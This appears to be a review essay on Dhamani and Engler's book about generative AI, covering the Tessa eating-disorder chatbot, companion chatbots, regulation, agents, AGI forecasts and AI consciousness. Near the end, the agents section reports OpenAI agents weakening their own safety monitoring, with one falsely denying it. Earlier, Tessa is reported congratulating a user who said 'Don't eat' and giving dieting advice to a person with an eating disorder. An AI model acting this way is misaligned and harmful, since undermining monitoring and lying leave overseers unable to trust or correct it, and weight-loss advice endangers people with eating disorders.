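The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, had run a helpline for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. Contacts had more than doubled since before the pandemic, many of the people contacting it were suicidal, and some waited 6 to 11 days for a reply. In March 2023, four days after the helpline's staff formally told NEDA that they had unionised, NEDA announced that it would lay them off and move to a chatbot called Tessa. NEDA denied that the decision was related to the union, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*.

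The version of Tessa that researchers built with NEDA's money chose from a limited set of prewritten replies. In a small study, college students who used it had a larger drop in concerns about their weight and shape than a control group did. But when Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal and one user answered "Don't eat", it congratulated the user on the hard work.

In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers. Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried the chatbot in May 2023. It told her she could lose one to two pounds a week and should aim for a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that she sent screenshots to NEDA, which took Tessa down less than a day later, on 30 May.

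Dhamani presents this too as misuse by people who did not understand the technology. However, NEDA says Cass never told it about the new feature, while the head of Cass says the contract covered the change. If NEDA is right, a better understanding of LLMs would not have helped it much, because it did not know it was using generative AI. It needed more control over changes to a product it was offering to vulnerable people. The scripted version also had failures, so generative AI was not the whole problem.

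### Professional work and education

Both cases fit the second edition's judgement, in Manning's summary, that LLMs "aren't ready to replace professionals in many industries". By late 2026, though, AI had begun to take over some narrow tasks. In October, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The state already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications. The pilot is still a long way from replacing doctors. Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. After that, the AI prescribes without prior approval, and a doctor reviews its decisions afterwards up to the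 500th patient, then checks a weekly sample.

Chapter 6 of the first edition, previewed in Manning's *Accelerating productivity*, also covers how professionals use LLMs as assistants for doctors' paperwork, legal research, finance, creative work and programming. It then discusses the use and misuse of AI in education, the detection of AI-written text and the effect on jobs. These are many topics for 31 pages, and education and jobs get only about four pages each, going by the contents list on obalkyknih.cz, a Czech database of book covers and contents. The second edition changes a heading that called LLMs a "programming sidekick" to "programming partner", as Manning's *Machine-augmented work* shows. Even "partner" now seems modest for agents that can write large amounts of code with little supervision.

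### Companionship and emotional reliance

Dhamani's two categories don't cover every harm. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night is not an adversary and may fully understand what an LLM is. The first edition devotes a 28-page chapter to relationships with chatbots, almost as much space as it gives to work, education and jobs together. The chapter begins with a boy who asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to marry him. Dhamani and Engler then discuss loneliness and attachment theory, a psychological account of how people bond with those who give them comfort and security. On Manning's page for the second edition, under *Human connections*, they add that some chatbots are designed as companions, while others "take on those roles unintentionally".

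In Dhamani's explanation, chatbots have no wants or needs, so they offer company without "another person's messy emotions". Her most striking example is a Japanese holographic companion, an anime-style character whose developer has issued more than 4,000 marriage certificates. The number is evidence that the idea appeals to people, but it doesn't measure how many of them live as if they were married. *Falling in Love With a Chatbot* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) describes a woman who married an AI persona on her phone in late 2025, and says such ceremonies have no legal standing in Japan.

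A chatbot companion that is always available and patient can comfort someone who has nobody else. But users don't have to give anything in return, and the chatbot may never disagree with them. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argued on KQED that chatbots that never push back are dangerous. Dhamani thinks the biggest risk is undue trust from people who believe a chatbot is conscious. But a man whom Hadero (2024) interviewed said "But the feelings, they get you". He became attached to his companion even though he knew it was a program, so explaining how LLMs work would not have prevented his attachment.

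Some of the best evidence comes from two joint studies by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They found that few people form an emotional bond with ChatGPT, but those who do are often its heaviest users, as Brookings reports. People who had the most emotional conversations with it also reported more loneliness. In one of the studies, about 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person a type of conversation but largely let participants choose how much time to spend, so heavy use might make people lonelier, or lonely people might use chatbots more.

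OpenAI (2025) estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be about 1.2 million people.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed on 14 October (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The book's second edition, according to Manning,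 divides responsibility between developers, who should explain a model's limits, organisations, which should keep people involved, and users, who should check its answers. A child in distress is unlikely to check a chatbot's answers, and the states want to hold the developer liable.

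## Responsible practice, regulation and the future of AI

In chapter 8 of the first edition, Dhamani and Engler set out what they want done. Manning's *What's next for AI and LLMs* lists seven practices for using LLMs responsibly. Three, on data privacy, safety training and detection, return to subjects from earlier chapters. The other four are documenting datasets, explaining how systems work, limiting user engagement and keeping humans in the loop. Manning's free preview gives only the headings for these four, but all are established ideas, and each depends on different people to carry it out.

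### Practices for developers and organisations

The people who assemble a dataset are responsible for documenting it. The best-known format is the datasheet, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her colleagues proposed in 2018. The makers of a dataset answer a list of questions, such as why they collected the data, whom it represents, how they cleaned it and what nobody should use it for. Datasheets mainly address bias. A hospital buying a model that summarises patient notes might learn from the datasheet that nearly all the training notes came from clinics in one country, and test the model on its own patients' notes before using it. But a datasheet doesn't repair skewed data, and it is hard to write one for text scraped from the web, because the makers haven't read most of it. Companies also have a reason to be vague, since a precise list of sources helps copyright owners to sue.

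Dhamani and Engler discuss explainability and transparency under the same heading as bias. Transparency means disclosing facts about a system, such as its training data, test results and known failures. Explainability is harder because it means showing why a model gave a particular answer. A bank that screens loan applications with an LLM can publish its error rates for different groups without knowing why the model rejected one applicant. Asking the model doesn't solve this, because it will write a plausible reason whether or not that reason affected the decision.

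Disclosure is more achievable, but it is of little use if nobody can check it. Rumman Chowdhury, a researcher on responsible AI, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the field needs clear definitions of an algorithmic audit and legal protection for outside assessors and ethical hackers. She also thinks the field lacks "legitimate, empowered institutions".

Limits on engagement address emotional reliance on chatbots. Suppose a company tests two versions of a companion chatbot. Late in the evening, one suggests that the user phone a friend, and the other asks the user another question. If the company measures success in minutes of use, the second version will win, even if nobody there wants to make users dependent. The company could set a time limit or measure something else, such as whether users feel better off a month later. Either change may cost it money, so limits on engagement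 are probably the recommendation that companies are least likely to follow unprompted. Nathaniel Lubin has made a similar case about online platforms (summarized in Berkman Klein Center, 2024). He suggests rethinking their focus on engagement and using public health tools to monitor groups at risk, such as teenagers. Manning's *The future of responsible AI* shows that Dhamani and Engler list dependency and emotional harm as a separate risk in the second edition.

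Keeping a human in the loop, someone who approves or corrects the model's output before it takes effect, is up to the organisation that uses the system. This should catch hallucinations and bad decisions, but the reviewer needs enough time, knowledge and authority to reject the output. An employee who reviews 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each. In the Avianca case, Peter LoDuca was the human in the loop, but he signed the filing without reading the cases it cited.

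The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also recommends reducing risk at several points, including datasets, models, organisational processes and professional training. It argues that this takes a wider range of expertise than engineers have, which is close to Dhamani and Engler's central claim. However, companies can ignore good advice on all of these points unless a law or a customer requires them to follow it.

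### Regulation in North America, the EU and China

The first edition of Dhamani and Engler's book gives about 13 pages to AI regulation, according to its index. It covers North America first, then the EU and China, and finally corporate self-governance. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) cites a common shorthand for the three powers' approaches to digital policy, in which the United States is "market-driven", the EU "rights-driven" and China "state-driven".

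The labels fitted reasonably well in 2023, when Dhamani and Engler were writing. The US government relied on voluntary promises from AI companies and then on an executive order that President Biden signed in October. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act, which bans a few uses of AI and puts strict duties on others, such as screening job applicants. China already had binding rules for public generative AI services, including a requirement to uphold "core socialist values".

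The AI Act became law in August 2024, and its first bans took effect six months later. Since August 2025, companies that release general-purpose models in the EU have had to publish a summary of their training data, a basic form of dataset documentation. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

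In the United States, President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Ho, 2025) contrasted the EU's progress on rules with the new administration's priority of "enhancing America's dominance in AI". The contrast is less clear now. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. But early access to the most powerful models does little to address biased hiring tools or lonely users, which are closer to the book's main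 concerns.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), Congress had passed none of its three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Some states have acted, including California, where a September 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

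The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, fears a federal law that would require only basic disclosures and stop states from requiring more. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. The institute also objects to self-governance, saying that AI firms must not "write the rules of their own game". Companies know their systems best and can change their policies faster than legislatures can change laws, but they can drop a policy when it becomes expensive.

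### A global governance body

Chapter 8 of the first edition ends with about three pages on a potential framework for a global AI governance body. Manning's public outline doesn't describe the body's powers or members. Chowdhury had called for a similar institution in April 2023, in an article that the Berkman Klein Center (2023) excerpts. She argued that generative AI causes social, economic and political disruption that no single government, company or civil society group can deal with.

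Brookings starts from much the same premise but prefers a "network of networks" that links governments, companies, researchers and civil society, since no single body could have enough knowledge and capacity. Such a network can adapt quickly, and if one part fails, others can carry on.

The two designs differ most in enforcement. A network can share test results among willing countries, but it can't stop a country that ignores them. A central body could do so only if the United States and China gave it the power to inspect their companies, and neither seems close to doing that. The Carnegie Endowment expects strategic rivalry to limit any new institution and thinks some fragmentation is inevitable.

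Global AI governance is so far closer to the network than to a single institution. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others can discuss the subject. Neither can inspect or fine a company. Dhamani and Engler may also have become less attached to the idea of a single institution, because the outline of the second edition mentions "paths toward global AI governance" and drops the word "body".

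### Predictions and AI agents

In both editions, the chapter on the future of AI opens with a 1995 *Newsweek* article by the astronomer Clifford Stoll, who called the enthusiasm for telecommuting and virtual communities "baloney" and predicted that "no online database will replace your daily newspaper". Dhamani and Engler reply that the internet did much more than he expected. It made government more democratic in some ways and connected people across the world, but it also strengthened authoritarians and has been linked to growing isolation. Stoll badly underestimated the internet, while the visionaries he mocked were too optimistic about what it would do for democracy, and people can make both mistakes about AI.

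The second edition of Dhamani and Engler's book adds a chapter on how developers design AI agents and "where they are headed". An agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and proposes an action, such as a web search or a command. A program carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action.

Agents now do a lot of routine office work. *AI startup Numa raises $45 million to help car dealerships* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the start-up, which is unrelated to Numa Dhamani, has agents working in more than 1,500 dealerships. Agents also do large engineering jobs. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub used them to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent, more than 800,000 lines of code, in about three and a half months. The engineer who led the work estimated that it would once have taken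 a whole team a year or two.

Long tasks make human review harder. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and never notices its own mistakes, it will complete 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. Real agents correct many of their mistakes, but a person who sees only the finished work may miss a bad decision made hours earlier.

The second edition has a heading for "autonomy and emergent agentic risks", and ABC News (October 2026) reports two examples in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. In both, OpenAI's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. Turing Post therefore recommends controlling what agents can access and do, as well as checking their answers. According to Manning, Dhamani's ebook *Trustworthy Generative AI* covers guardrails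 of this kind.

### Artificial general intelligence

Manning's *Frontiers of AI* shows that the last chapter of the second edition begins with a 2022 survey that gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) about a 50% chance of emerging before 2060. AGI has no agreed definition, but it usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The figure was already old when the second edition came out. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 about when machines would outperform people at every task. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the team's survey the year before.

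Some forecasts are now much shorter. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026) reports that Sentinel, another forecasting group, has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. These are small groups of specialists, and they use different definitions from the surveys, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But different definitions probably can't explain a gap of three decades, so 2060 is a poor basis for career planning for readers of the second edition.

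The most contentious claim about the book comes from the anonymous Goodreads reviewer who admired the first edition. The reviewer wrote that it ends by showing a "concerning connection to eugenics" among some leading AI thinkers, but named none of them. Eugenics is the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. The passage is probably in the section on AGI, where Manning's *Broadening the horizon* lists "utopian and dystopian arguments", but that section is behind a paywall.

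The likely source is an argument that Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres presented at a public event in July 2023 and published as a paper in 2024. Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023) advertised the event. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements, which Torres's *TESCREAL* lists as transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

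Gebru and Torres argue partly from history. They trace a line from people such as Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society, through later movements to the founders and funders of today's AI companies. They argue that the old ideal of a superior humanity survives in the goal of a superior intelligence. *Live Science* published a related critique of the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that can be used to rank people or machines. It reported that the AI researcher Sébastien Bubeck and his coauthors removed a definition of intelligence from a paper after critics told them about its links to race science.

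The other part is the engineering objection, summarized in Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), that AGI has "undefined" applications. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what load it must carry, but nobody can list everything a general system should do. Gebru and Torres would therefore rather build systems for specific tasks.

Hughes and Sennesh (2023) reply in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* that the acronym lumps together philosophies that contradict one another. Another objection is that an idea's origins don't show whether it is right. Someone can want AGI in order to cure diseases without ranking people by intelligence. The engineering argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives or the origins of their ideas. However, companies already sell general-purpose models and test them as best they can.

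### Consciousness

In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that LaMDA, one of the company's LLMs, was sentient. Dhamani distinguishes sentience, the ability to feel, from consciousness, which she defines as awareness of oneself. In *Writing the Book on Generative AI with Numa Dhamani*, she says there is no evidence that LLMs have either, and her main worry is that people who believe LLMs are sentient or conscious will trust them too much. She adds that if an LLM were conscious, sending it hateful text would be abuse and shutting it down would be cruel.

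She also points out that scientists can't agree on criteria for sentience in animals. This slightly weakens her first point, because without an agreed test it is hard to know what would count as evidence of consciousness in an LLM. A chatbot's statements about itself are little help, since it learned from text in which people describe their feelings.

Anthropic has since adopted a rule close to her hypothetical example. In October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, according to *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, October 2026). The ban took effect on 12 November and applies only in extreme cases, not to ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. The ban would not affect most users, and it would prevent some suffering if the models can suffer.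 But it could encourage the belief that worries Dhamani.

Mustafa Suleyman, who endorsed the second edition, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He has called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" (*Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, TechSpot, December 2026). He worries that models which learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control, whereas Dhamani worries about what people will believe about the models. Banning abusive users needn't teach a model anything, so Suleyman's objection applies more to how Anthropic trains its models than to the ban.
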